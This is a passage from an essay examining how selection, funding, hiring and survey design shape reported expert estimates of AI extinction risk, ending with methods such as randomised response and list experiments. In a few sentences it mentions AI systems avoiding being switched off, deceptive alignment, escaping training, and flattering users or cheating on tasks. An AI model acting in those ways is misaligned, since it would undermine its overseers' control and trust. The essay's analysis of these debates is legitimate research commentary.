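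Some differences in response rates probably lowered the estimate. People whose first degree was from Asia were 84% as likely as average to respond, and those who did respond gave higher probabilities of extinction or disempowerment.

### The same 5% from people who had hardly thought about it

Her best evidence comes from respondents with little interest in the subject. AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, on a scale from "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") to "a great deal". Those who chose "very little" or "a little" gave a median of 5%, the same as everyone else. Someone who has barely thought about a danger is unlikely to spend a quarter of an hour on a survey to publicise it. Only 10.3% of respondents said the subject had been a particular interest of theirs, so few can have come from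 the AI safety field.

This is a convincing answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey. But it also means that the 5% comes partly from people who had hardly considered the question. They answered in October 2023, five months after the one-sentence statement on extinction was widely reported. Some may have picked a small round number that sounded respectable, or borrowed one from scientists they admired, as Ravi did. Their answers are therefore poor evidence about how dangerous AI is. Respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher numbers, so at least more reflection didn't go with less worry.

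Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for his 2025 paper *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, and 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. But only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. This is one of the basic arguments for expecting a loss of control. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

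A survey that measures knowledge of AI safety and concern about AI risk at one moment can't show which came first. If sceptics know less, people in the AI safety field may conclude that they would worry more if they did the reading. It could equally be that people who find the first few pages unconvincing stop there, while those who are persuaded go on to learn the vocabulary.

### Chasing the people who stay away

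Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, went back to people who had not answered their survey and asked what they thought. The survey, run between 2012 and 2013, covered participants in two sets of conferences, members of the Greek AI association and the hundred most cited authors in the field. Of the 549 people invited, 170 answered. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused and told them that the questionnaire was biased and a waste of time.

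Müller and Bostrom then picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and urged them by personal email to take part. Three did, and they expected human-level AI no later than the average for their groups. This result did not support the suspicion that sceptics had stayed away, but three answers are too few to rule it out. The views of the 25 who still did not take part would matter most for testing it.

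A survey's results can depend heavily on whom it reaches. In one survey, participants in conferences on artificial general intelligence gave, on average, a 24% chance that human-level AI would be an existential catastrophe, while the most cited authors gave 8%, and either group could have been reported as "AI experts".

The London team had an even lower response rate than AI Impacts, though the size of the gap depends on which respondents are counted. The team invited 99,516 people and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the survey (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%), which used only completed surveys from people who had clicked to consent. O'Donovan and colleagues give their response rate as 7.6%. Grace gives it as 4% and contrasts it with her own 15%, which counts everyone who answered any question. The fairest comparison is between the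 people who finished, who made up 5.3% of those invited by the London team and 14% in Grace's survey, where finishing means reaching the last question.

AI Impacts' advantage may have shrunk since then. Grace implies that the 2024 survey went to tens of thousands of people. If it went to more than 20,000, the 1,580 answers would be a response rate of less than 8%.

A low response rate leaves more room for bias but doesn't prove it, since people who don't respond may simply be busy and hold the same views as everyone else. AI Impacts ran several checks on who was missing, while O'Donovan and colleagues mostly acknowledge that people interested in such questions probably don't represent the whole field. People who answer an unpaid survey on AI and society may care more than most about bias and misinformation. If so, self-selection could have made the 3% too low, just as critics think it made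 the 5% too high.

### Did the funders get what they wanted?

Scientific American also reported that AI Impacts has received grants from Open Philanthropy and other backers of effective altruism, and that some researchers suspect the funding influenced the wording of its survey questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who mapped those donors, told the magazine that people in AI were growing less willing to let the movement set the agenda.

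Grace writes in her FAQ that there is little incentive to please funders, because money for this kind of work has been easy to find. She adds that much of the money raised for the survey goes to respondents to reduce non-response bias, and that it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. Earlier, she told Scientific American that she had written a long piece on the arguments against the idea that AI will drive humanity extinct, and that her colleagues' beliefs varied more than people thought.

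Money is easy to find, so Grace has no need to flatter anyone. This is a reasonable defence against the charge of rigging the answers. It works less well against the milder charge that donors who worry about extinction will pay for a survey that asks about it, and that newspapers will then report the answer. This can happen without anyone behaving dishonestly, and the easy funding confirms that there is plenty of money for research on this subject.

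The choice of question matters on the other side too. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policymakers should work on harms the public already cares about instead of speculating about future ones. Their survey asked for one main worry, which was likely to favour that conclusion because people seldom name an unlikely disaster over an everyday problem. Most people who buy fire insurance, for example, wouldn't name a house fire as their main worry.

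### What did 59 leaders show?

The people at the February 2026 summit came because they already worked on existential risk, so nobody expected them to represent AI researchers in general. Their lowest estimate of that risk was 5%, the median among AI researchers in 2023. Their highest was 95%, and half of their estimates were between 14% and 50%.

Unlike the AI Impacts question, theirs stopped at 2100, which should lower the estimates, and covered every cause, which should raise them. One attendee was thinking mostly of nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation. Another put extinction below 10% and thought disempowerment was much more likely, but said disempowerment might not even be bad. A headline that "AI safety leaders see a 25% chance of extinction" would misrepresent both attendees' views.

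Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that the sample was narrower than the label "leaders" suggested. He thought the organisers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of views, which by his estimate accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. He also said the poll results echoed the reading list, where the organisers had included memos by prominent members of that cluster arguing for more work on people using AI to seize power. After the poll, in which 43 of the 59 said this work deserved more resources, the organisers announced a consensus.

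The organiser who replied agreed that an event about existential risk selects for people who worry about it, and that talks and popular memos had emphasised the risk Kulveit named. But the organisers had soon switched to ranking memos by attendees' votes, and memos about that risk did well. The organiser thought that many people had probably answered the survey before reading much. Using timestamps to compare early answers with late ones could settle that point.

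Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this reply had missed Kulveit's point. He named five groups that worry about existential risk but fall outside the cluster Kulveit meant: MIRI, the campaigners for a pause, academic machine-learning researchers, people who study how many AI systems and institutions interact, and Anthropic. One summit attendee estimated that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Ngo was more concerned that the survey averaged the field's few original thinkers with many people who weren't leading anyone. To test the summit's diversity, he suggested checking whether the organisers had invited the strongest critics from each group, and he guessed that it would do neither very well nor terribly.

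Kulveit and Ngo both take the danger seriously, so they weren't accusing the attendees of exaggerating it. Their complaint was about selection and deference.

### An older puzzle about private numbers

In 2021 Rob Bensinger, who works at MIRI, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term risks from AI, and 44 answered anonymously. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and the median answer was 20%. He also asked how likely the same outcome was as a result of AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

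These numbers suggest that people in the field were toning down their views in public. The year before, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had published one of the best-known public estimates in his book *The Precipice*, a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from AI within a century. The medians in Bensinger's anonymous survey were two or three times as high.

But Yudkowsky has been far more pessimistic in public than Bensinger's median respondent was in private, so comparing the survey with his views instead of Ord's reverses the result. People who publish estimates aren't a random sample of the field, and Bensinger's 44 respondents may have been more worried than the 73 people who didn't reply. Bensinger's questions were also broader than Ord's, since a future can fall far short of its potential without a catastrophe.

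### Where could incentives have changed the answers?

Respondents to the AI Impacts and London surveys seem to have had little to gain by misreporting their beliefs. AI Impacts paid the same for every answer, and one reply among 2,778 would not earn a researcher a grant or a reprimand. The surveys were not perfectly anonymous, since AI Impacts knew enough about who had answered to look up details of those who hadn't. But an engineer nervous about sharing her views would worry about her manager and colleagues, not the people running the survey.

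Anonymous answers to AI Impacts' surveys hardly changed as it became much more respectable to voice concern about AI risk, which also suggests that social pressure had little effect on them. The median probability respondents gave for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, when raising the subject could still damage a researcher's reputation. It was 5% again in 2022 and 2023, by which time heads of AI companies were signing statements about the risk.

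MIT Sloan describes a 2025 study of AI risks in which experts answered three rounds of questions anonymously, partly to limit the influence of their individual interests. But as Owen's case showed, anonymity can't remove the influence those interests have on what people sincerely believe.

The London data contain hints of such an influence. Researchers at companies were more likely than others to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. Their pay may have shaped their opinions, or people who worry less about AI may be more willing to work in industry. But employer made little difference on a question where AI companies had a great deal of money at stake. Among industry researchers, 43% thought companies should train models only on text and images whose creators had given explicit permission, compared with 47% of academics. AI Impacts also found that the median researcher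 in both industry and academia gave at least a 5% chance of extinction or a similar outcome.

Incentives could most plausibly have mattered at the summit. Many attendees lead organisations that raise money to reduce these risks, and they know one another. They also chose whether to let the organisers share their answers, so anyone with an embarrassing answer could have refused. But the organisers published no names, so attendees had little to gain by giving false answers. Years of working among worried people seem more likely to have affected what they said.

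Yet selection alone could explain the whole gap. In the AI Impacts survey, the mean answer to the extinction question was 16.2%, three times the median, because a minority gave very high numbers. Suppose the AI safety field recruited only from researchers who put the risk at 10% or more, and all other researchers averaged 3%. To produce the overall mean of 16.2%, the first group would have to average about 29% if it made up 51% of researchers, or about 38% if it made up 38%. A field that hired at random from that group, and never changed anyone's mind, would therefore have a mean close to the 34% found at the summit.

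An audience at Harvard shows how strong self-selection can be among people who mostly don't earn a living from the subject. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed people just before a talk on AI risk, using nearly the same question that AI Impacts' respondents answered. Their mean answer was 50.5%, well above that of the leaders at the summit. Not all of the difference comes from who turned up, because the Harvard organisers added a condition about AI development continuing unimpeded, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the two surveys.

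Pressure from funding, friendship and shared memos would produce the same gap. The summit survey would look the same if each of the 59 leaders would have said 12% in a different career, and years of such pressure had doubled or tripled their estimates. The spread of answers is a little evidence against strong conformity, since people copying their neighbours would be unlikely to give answers ranging from 5% to 95%. The attendees also leaned slightly against putting more resources into work on misaligned AI takeover, the danger the field was founded to prevent, which would be odd if they were trying to raise money for that work. But Kulveit pointed out that some may have pictured a fixed budget and others a growing one, so this result may mean little.

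*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) suggests that the comparison group may be biased too, because surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who think a technology will probably end in disaster have a reason not to spend their careers building it. Part of the gap between 5% and 25% may therefore come from worried people avoiding ordinary AI research, as well as from the AI safety field attracting them.

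## Do hiring and funding select for concern?

AI safety leaders may give higher estimates of the risk than other AI researchers simply because worried people join the field. But few people can stay without a job or a grant, so employers and donors help decide whose estimates outsiders hear. Hiring and funding choices can greatly change a profession's stated views even if everyone in it is honest, as happened in cardiology.

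### How honest doctors came to recommend deadly drugs

An irregular heartbeat sets off most heart attacks, and in the 1970s some cardiologists hoped that drugs to steady it would save lives. Bernard Lown of Harvard, who proposed the idea, warned that the drugs could also make an irregular heartbeat worse. His group judged the drugs by whether patients survived, which took years, while Joel Morganroth and Robert Winkle checked whether the heartbeat steadied, which took days or weeks and cost far less.

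*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) describes how drug companies sought out and funded academic researchers who used the quick method. With that money the researchers published prolifically, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and soon cardiologists without industry funding were using the quick method too. When Winkle noticed that the drugs might have deadly side effects and began testing them more rigorously, the companies cancelled his contracts. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs greatly increased patients' chances of dying. By one estimate they had already killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands.

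Morganroth recommended much the same method before and after he worked with the industry. He could honestly say that the money hadn't changed his mind, but the companies had picked him because of what he already thought.

Holman and Bruner tested whether selection alone could mislead a profession by simulating 20 researchers who choose between a drug and no treatment. Patients recover 50% of the time without the drug and 45% with it, but each researcher has her own way of deciding what counts as a recovery, so the drug looks better to some of them than it is. In each round, a researcher runs 50 to 100 trials of the option she thinks is better, then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of her contacts. Occasionally a researcher leaves, and a newcomer copies the method of an existing researcher, most often a productive one. A company pays for extra trials by anyone whose method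 makes the drug look at least three percentage points better than it is.

In the simulation, even modest company funding made the researchers much less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding lowered their chances further, although none of them paid attention to who funded her. The company had no effect when all the researchers used the same method, because it couldn't favor one method over another.

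The same process could change a field's estimates of AI risk. Suppose a fifth of researchers reason about what a very capable system would do to achieve its goals, and put the risk at 20%. The rest extrapolate from how current systems behave, and put it at 2%. Each researcher normally trains three students, who adopt her method, but a donor finds the first method more illuminating and pays for its users to train seven each.

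| | Share using the first method | Average estimate of the risk |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 20% | 5.6% |
| After one generation | 37% | 8.6% |
| After two | 58% | 12.4% |
| After three | 76% | 15.7% |

The average nearly triples, even though nobody has exaggerated or changed their mind. It would instead fall to 2.3% over three generations if an AI company paid for the second method on the same terms.

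This doesn't show that the donor is wrong. The drug in the simulation is, by assumption, worse than no treatment, so the company always backs misleading methods. A donor who backed the better method would bring the field to the truth sooner. But AI researchers can't test which method is better the way cardiologists eventually could, by counting deaths in a trial.

### The people who stay to the end

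The economist Philip Trammell has described a filter that doesn't depend on money. *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025) quotes the core of his essay. Someone hears an unusual claim, for example that AI safety is the best use of philanthropic money, and a first round of arguments for it. If she finds them weak, she leaves. Otherwise she raises her remaining objections and hears a second round, and so on. How strong an argument seems to her depends partly on its actual strength and partly on chance.

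If 1,000 people start on a case with five steps, and 70% of those still listening are convinced at each step, 700 are left after the first step, then 490, 343, 240 and 168. Only 17% of those who started believe the conclusion, but 70% of the 240 who heard all five steps do, so believers can truthfully say that most people who have engaged with the whole case agree with them.

The 832 doubters left after rejecting different steps, some the first and others the third, and at every step most listeners thought the doubters were wrong. A believer can therefore meet a hundred sceptics and find that each one's reason for doubt is unpopular even among people who know the arguments. This is reassuring for the believer, but Trammell points out that it can happen whether or not the claim is true.

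If a better argument convinced 90% of people at each step, 590 of the 1,000 would end up believing it, instead of 168. Agreement among those who heard the whole argument would rise much less, from 70% to 90%. An outsider therefore learns more from how many people gave up, and why, than from how much the remaining people agree. Unfortunately, people who give up on an argument early rarely write about it.

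In the comments, Raemon, a LessWrong regular, said he had judged the case for AI risk by its critics' replies. He had put off accepting the case because a clever arguer might have talked him into it. Over four years he read the replies, thought they missed the main points, and became more worried. Noosphere89 agreed that bad rebuttals are some evidence for a claim, but thought the filter so strong that a reader can learn little from them. Reading the replies is better than counting how many people take each side. But if the people best able to refute the argument lost interest early, the replies Raemon read may not have been the strongest possible.

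Off-putting behaviour can strengthen the filter, even if nobody intends it to. Another commenter compared it to scam emails that mention Nigeria, which drive away everyone except the people most likely to pay. If a movement opens with an implausible claim or has a rude leader, critics will leave before they reach the rest of its case, and its members will notice that nobody has refuted that case.

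Some people who worry about AI think critics make too much of such filters. One argued that a reader can usually make up for selection with a few extra minutes of searching, since both sides of the AI debate have plenty of advocates. This is a fair answer for a reader who is willing to search, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what informed people think and so asks those who stayed in the field.

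The same selection happens at AI companies. Engineers who doubt the case for building ever more capable models are likely to leave, so those who stay hear few objections to it.

### What happens when an employer asks?

Safety organisations have understandable reasons to want staff who are worried about AI. They often pay less than AI companies, so an employee who doesn't care about the danger may leave as soon as she gets a better offer. She may also learn things in confidence that would help someone build more powerful systems. A director with ten staff and a year's funding may not want to spend time debating whether the organisation should exist.

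Interviews are private, so it is hard to say how often these employers ask applicants how worried they are. They may not need to, because the question "Why do you want to work here?" gives applicants a chance to express concern, and applicants can usually learn what the organisation believes from its website. Where an employer advertises also affects who applies. Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, was still recruiting on the Effective Altruism Forum in December 2024, and many of the forum's readers were already worried about AI.

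An applicant can gain a lot by overstating her concern. Someone who privately puts the risk at 2% might say 15% in an interview and get a job worth $50,000 a year more than her next best offer. The employer is unlikely to catch her, because the reasons for worry are public and she can learn them in a weekend.

Suppose 40 of 100 equally able applicants are worried about AI risk, and ten of the other 60 are prepared to fake it, so 50 say they are worried. An employer who hires only from those 50 will have a staff who all profess concern, a fifth of them insincerely, and will have turned away every doubter who told the truth. If the employer hadn't asked, it would have hired more doubters, but they would have had no reason to lie in the interview. Asking applicants about their beliefs can therefore turn honest disagreement into preference falsification, and it selects the doubters who are best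 at pretending.

Someone applying to an AI company may be tempted to play up her fears about AI to join its safety team, or to play them down to join the team that trains its models.

### Epoch and Mechanize

Epoch is an example of an organisation with safety-minded donors that employed people who were less worried. Tamay Besiroglu, who helped found it in 2022, left in April 2025 with two colleagues, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil, to start Mechanize. The company builds simulated workplaces where AI systems can practise doing people's jobs, and it aims to automate all work. The announcement drew a good deal of online abuse of Besiroglu, according to *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) in Fortune.

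People who worried about AI felt that the three had used what they learned at a safety-funded institute to speed up the technology. Chris_Leong, in *Chris_Leong’s Shortform*, concluded that forecasting organisations need to be more careful about whom they hire. Leong wanted them to employ people with a range of views, as a check on bias, but thought this works only if the less worried ones don't then "cash in on the AI boom". In Leong's view, people will otherwise stop speaking freely to forecasters, and donors will have less reason to fund their work.

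An Epoch employee replied that this attitude would lead to "an intellectual bubble". The employee argued that people will naturally use what they know for purposes they think are good, and that the safety community would be worse off relying only on forecasts from committed advocates. Leong answered that everyone should listen to the best forecasters whatever their views, and that whom to fund was a separate question. The heart drug example suggests the two are hard to separate, since a forecaster without funding publishes fewer forecasts and trains fewer successors.

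Another participant asked whether Leong's rule would also apply to people who had left OpenAI over safety. If former employees may use their experience only in ways their old employer would approve of, those people should have kept quiet. I think this is the most awkward question for anyone who wants a general rule, and Leong conceded that the issue was complex. A narrower rule, such as one against departing staff taking unpublished data or test questions, would be easier to defend.

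Better interviews probably would not have prevented the split, because Barnett's scepticism was already public and Besiroglu was Epoch's associate director from the start. The director, Jaime Sevilla, says he co-founded Epoch to get more evidence about AI risk and became more sceptical as he learned more. He also says his colleagues' views vary.

A question about probabilities would also have missed part of the disagreement, because two applicants could both put the chance of a bad outcome at 15% and still disagree about whether to delay advanced AI. Sevilla wrote that he wouldn't wait 100 years for it even if the delay cut the chance of it being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would die in the meantime. He didn't think this was the real choice.

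The founders of Mechanize had clearly heard the arguments for alarm. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) reply in detail to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They argue that AI systems will pass through many levels of power between harmless and unstoppable, so developers will be able to find and fix problems along the way, as engineers did with cars and planes. They take some dangers seriously, such as systems that flatter users or cheat on tasks, but think the case for extinction yields no testable predictions.

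Less worried people can also belong to close groups with shared views. *aog's Shortform* describes a circle around Epoch with its own ideas, including slow progress towards powerful AI, eventual explosive economic growth, and optimism about keeping AI systems under control. Its members developed many of these ideas together, so their views are not independent.

In February 2023 Epoch was raising funds to last until September 2025. One commenter asked whether it should offer to return the unspent money if its views changed in the meantime. The commenter wasn't sure, and noted that the donors had arguably received the research they paid for. But a rule that institutes should make such offers would give every safety-funded institute a reason to avoid becoming less worried.

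### Does the biggest funder avoid the most alarmed people?

Critics such as Weiss-Blatt say that donors pay for alarm. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessWrong, made almost the opposite complaint in 2024 about Open Philanthropy, the field's largest funder. He wrote that he couldn't think of anyone he would credit with creating or shaping the field who could still get Open Philanthropy's funding for the work they considered most important. He named thirteen people, including Yudkowsky, Kokotajlo, Jessica Taylor, Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

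According to Habryka, Open Philanthropy wanted grantees who posed no risk to its reputation and wouldn't say anything weird or controversial. He said it would never tell them this, but would give less money to those who didn't take the hint. He called some of this speculation but was confident about the broad trend. He later named two exceptions, and accepted that the funder had supported nearly everyone on his list in 2022, directly or indirectly. He has a stake in the matter, because his own organisation was among those he said could no longer get a grant.

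If he is right, a young researcher who wants a grant should sound worried but reasonable. Putting the risk at 10% and proposing better tests would be safer than putting it at 95% and demanding a shutdown. Funding would then make the field look more moderate than it is, at least at the alarmed end. But Habryka's list includes Hanson, a long-standing critic of the case for AI doom. If the thirteen have anything in common, it is that they say unpopular things, so a funder that avoided them would also lose bold sceptics.

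Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that it turns down most of what it sees, for many reasons, and that most of the guesses he had heard about those reasons were wrong. He said it often thinks a project is good but a better fit for another donor. He also said it had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it on fundamental points, including whether AI poses a catastrophic risk.

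Muehlhauser did confirm part of Habryka's related complaint that Good Ventures, the foundation that supplies most of the money, avoided anything "even slightly right of center". Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. Muehlhauser thought this fell far short of Habryka's claim, and said that other donors had millions available for such work. Habryka replied that those donors were small by comparison, and that applicants needed to know what Good Ventures would accept. He estimated that Good Ventures provided about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly for his own team, and Habryka conceded that the share might be much lower there.

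Both men could be describing the same funder accurately, since it might support hundreds of quiet dissenters and still avoid a dozen famous ones. Checking this would require the successful and rejected applications, along with the applicants' public views. Outsiders can't see the rejections, and Habryka's list can't replace them because it doesn't show who applied.

Muehlhauser doesn't seem to want the most alarmed people to keep quiet. In a later post, giving his personal view rather than the funder's, he wrote that people who believe superintelligence would kill everyone should argue it "loudly and repeatedly". Since 2010, his own reasoning had led him to think that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or disempower everyone. But he was less sure when he also took account of what other thoughtful people believed. He could honestly give either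 answer in a survey, depending on the wording of the question.

Open Philanthropy's money may have its largest effect through the people it helps to train. Muehlhauser says that most of its spending on AI risk has gone to developing talent and to basic research, because Open Philanthropy is so uncertain about the size of the danger. This is sensible, but Holman and Bruner's simulation suggests that such spending also gives a funder its most lasting influence, since newcomers learn their methods from whoever can afford to teach them.

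### Paying people to disagree

Funders have also offered prizes to anyone who could change their minds. In 2022 the Future Fund, financed by Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency business, announced a competition to challenge its basic assumptions about AI. The fund collapsed with the business that November, while people were still working on their entries. Open Philanthropy then took up the idea, saying in *Pre-Announcing the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* that it wanted to keep testing its own arguments. *Announcing the Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft and Favaloro, 2023) offered $225,000 for six winning essays and described the prizes as much smaller than the Future Fund's.

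The contest drew 135 entries, and most of the winners argued for less worry. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists two first prizes of $50,000. One went to three authors who argued that financial markets are not pricing in transformative AI within 30 years, and the other to Quintin Pope, who argued that human evolution is no evidence that AI systems will suddenly escape their training. Other prizes went to essays such as "Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default" and "Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe".

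Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for a tournament that Open Philanthropy called the best recent challenge to its views on AI. It had already recommended $6.3 million in grants for the institute's future work, so at least one source of such challenges had steady support.

When a reader asked in the forum discussion of the results how far the essays had changed the funder's views, Schukraft replied that staff held a range of opinions and that even the judges' views had not moved "a ton". He said the winners were naturally more sceptical than the funder because it had asked for challenges. Readers wanted to know which arguments had persuaded anyone. One was upset that the funder seemed to be growing less worried just as the danger became urgent, so even a prize for criticism can lose a funder some goodwill among the people it supports.

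The judges may have been right not to change their views much, since good essays can still be wrong. Still, the contest shows that sceptics could win money and praise from the field's main donor. It was a poor way to earn a living, however, because the prizes averaged about $1,700 per entry, and a single $50,000 prize could not pay for ten years of training students. Few people might therefore develop Pope's argument further, even if it is as good as any in the field.

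### What could employers and funders change?

An employer could stop asking applicants what they believe and judge them on samples of their work. Applicants who doubt the risk would then have less reason to feign concern. But the employer would know less about who is likely to leave for a company like Mechanize, and a contract would only partly protect it. Staff can be forbidden to take confidential data, but they would still know what they had learned about building good tests.

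Hiring known sceptics would bring more disagreement into the office, provided there were several of them. A lone doubter among twenty worried colleagues would face the kind of pressure Asch's subjects did. Sceptics would also need a chance of promotion, because one who knows she will never run a team has a good reason to adopt her colleagues' view. One participant in the Epoch discussion thought the institute should have kept Besiroglu out of leadership, but Chris_Leong doubted that an employer could permanently pass over a competent person without damaging the workplace.

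New donors could make the field less dependent on one funder's preferences, but they might also make the problem worse. Holman and Bruner added a public science agency to their simulation. When the agency funded the most productive researchers, it did further damage, because the company's money had made many of them productive. When it ignored work the company had paid for, the researchers became much more likely to reach the right answer. A new donor in AI safety could likewise disregard papers financed by the largest funder or the AI companies. This would be unpopular, and unfair to people who had done good work with the only money available.

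Trammell's filter needs a different remedy, such as paying people to hear the whole case even if they would rather leave. A donor could choose 30 capable scientists at random from outside the field, have them spend a month studying the best arguments from both sides, and publish all their conclusions. The scientists' pay would have to be independent of their answers, and critics such as Barnett would have to choose half the reading. At $20,000 per scientist, this would cost $600,000, nearly three times the prize money in the 2023 contest.

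## Can survey methods draw out hidden beliefs?

Someone who overstated her fears to get a job at a safety institute has a reason to keep overstating them on a questionnaire. An engineer who has spent years telling colleagues at an AI company that the danger is science fiction has a reason to keep saying so, even if he has privately begun to worry. Survey researchers have dealt with similar problems for decades, because people also misreport drug use, bribes and prejudice. A blood test can sometimes check an answer about drug use, but no comparable test exists for a belief about human extinction. The methods that might help are therefore those that work without anyone knowing a respondent's true answer.

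Blair, Coppock and Moor (*When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, 2020) argue that a question's sensitivity leads people to misreport only when four conditions all hold. They have someone in mind whose reaction matters to them, such as a manager. They think that person could learn or guess their answer. They think they know which answer the person would prefer. And they expect a different answer to have bad consequences for them, for other people or for a group they care about. A survey can't change what a manager prefers, so most methods try to convince respondents that the manager can't learn or guess their answer.

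### Anonymous to whom?

The simplest method is to promise anonymity and keep the promise. In a small field, keeping it takes more than deleting names. For example, AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reported the survey of about 125 alignment researchers discussed earlier. It came with the raw anonymised data, a tool for filtering them and a list of employers whose staff had taken part. Men outnumbered women by almost nine to one, so about 13 of the respondents were women. About 18% of all respondents helped to lead an alignment organisation. If women were as likely to do so as men, the sample included only two or three women in leadership, and anyone who knew the field could have listed the few people they might be.

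Publishing individual responses lets other people check the analysis. But a researcher who expects her answers to appear in a public file next to her sex, seniority and years of experience may answer as if her name were attached. Organisers can reduce this risk by reporting only on groups of ten or more and collecting only the details they need. They could also ask a university outside the field to hold the data, because in a field this small the person running the survey may sit on the panel that judges the respondent's next grant application.

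Even perfect anonymity protects only the individual. In the discussion of *Existential risk from AI survey results*, one respondent to Rob Bensinger's 2021 survey wrote about the worry of "making myself or the community seem a bit weird". This respondent answered honestly anyway, but felt odd putting 65% on outcomes that reputable colleagues would probably put at 10%. Someone else might have given a lower number to protect the field's image. Similarly, a nonprofit employee who doubts the risk might give a higher number than they believe, for fear that a low average would put off donors. Hiding who said what would not remove either motive, because the published average could do the harm without anyone being identified.

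### Hiding an answer behind a birthday

Some respondents don't trust the organisers either. Stanley Warner proposed randomised response for them in 1965. In this method, chance decides which question a person answers, and only that person knows which it was.

Suppose an organiser wants to know how many people at safety nonprofits privately put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 2%. Each respondent thinks of a relative's birthday, which the organiser doesn't know. If it falls between January and September, a chance of about three in four, she considers the statement "I put the chance below 2%". Otherwise she considers "I put the chance at 2% or more". She then replies "true" or "false" without revealing which statement she had. A reply of "true" could come from someone who puts the chance below 2% and has a relative born in May, or from someone who puts it at 2% or more and has a relative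 born in November.

The organiser can't decode any single reply, but can work out the overall share. Let p be the chance of getting the direct statement and S the true share of doubters. The share who reply "true" should then be

p × S + (1 − p) × (1 − S).

Solving for S gives Warner's estimator:

S = (share replying "true" − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1).

If 120 of 300 people reply "true", the estimate is (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.5, or 30%.

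The protection is only partial. Doubters are three times as likely as worriers to say "true", so an employer who saw that reply and knew that 30% of staff were doubters should raise the chance that this employee is a doubter from 30% to 56%. Making the two statements more equally likely would protect her more but make the estimate less precise. With 300 people and a true share of 30%, the 95% margin of error is about 11 percentage points when the direct statement comes up three times in four, and about 28 points when it comes up six times in ten.

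People also have to follow the instructions. A nervous doubter may reply "false" regardless of the birthday, because "false" sounds safer. If one in ten respondents did this, whatever their beliefs, the share of "true" replies would drop from 40% to 36%, and the estimate would drop from 30% to 22%.

### Counting statements

The list experiment is easier to follow. The organiser randomly divides respondents into two groups and shows the first group four harmless statements, for example:

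- I learned to program before I was twelve.
- I have lived in more than two countries.
- I mostly work from home.
- I have reviewed papers for a machine-learning conference.

One group of respondents sees four statements, and a second group sees the same four plus a fifth, "I put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 2%". Respondents say how many of the statements are true of them, but not which ones. If the average count is 1.9 in the first group and 2.2 in the second, the fifth statement accounts for the extra 0.3, so about 30% of respondents put the chance below 2%.

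A count of five would reveal a respondent's hidden belief, so the organiser has to choose harmless statements that are rarely all true of the same person. The respondent also has to believe that the organiser sees only the count.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the method with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the country's 2007 election. The list experiment and a direct question gave similar figures for how many people had received money from a party or politician. But the list experiment gave a clearly higher figure for how many had voted for someone because of the money. Apparently people would admit to taking the money but not to letting it sway them. Researchers may likewise admit to taking grants but not to being influenced by them. A list experiment wouldn't reveal that influence, though, if a researcher's views had drifted towards a donor's too slowly for the researcher to notice.

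Both methods did well in a rare test against a known result. In 2016 Bryn Rosenfeld, Kosuke Imai and Jacob Shapiro compared survey answers with the official count from an anti-abortion referendum in Mississippi. Direct questions badly understated the vote against the measure. The list experiment came closer, and randomised response was among the most accurate methods they tried.

### How much do people misreport?

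Blair and colleagues collected every list experiment they could find from the method's first thirty years, published or not, and compared the results with direct questions on the same subjects. They analysed 264 experiments in which the original researchers had expected people to misreport in a particular direction. Misreporting was typically below 10 percentage points, and close to zero on some subjects.

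The largest errors came from places where an honest answer could be dangerous. People overstated their support for authoritarian governments by an average of 14 points and understated their opposition by 8. They also understated vote buying by about 8 points. Blair and colleagues were surprised that the two kinds of question gave indistinguishable averages on prejudice over race, religion and sexual orientation. Across all the subjects where researchers had expected people to hide something, the average error was only 3.5 points. That figure comes from the later *Errata*, which corrects several figures in the review but leaves its conclusions unchanged.

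Individual studies sometimes found far more misreporting than these averages. List experiments are also so imprecise that even dozens of them can miss a moderate bias. Blair and colleagues' cautious reading is that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out on most subjects. They also heard from many scholars who had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and never published it, so the published studies may exaggerate misreporting.

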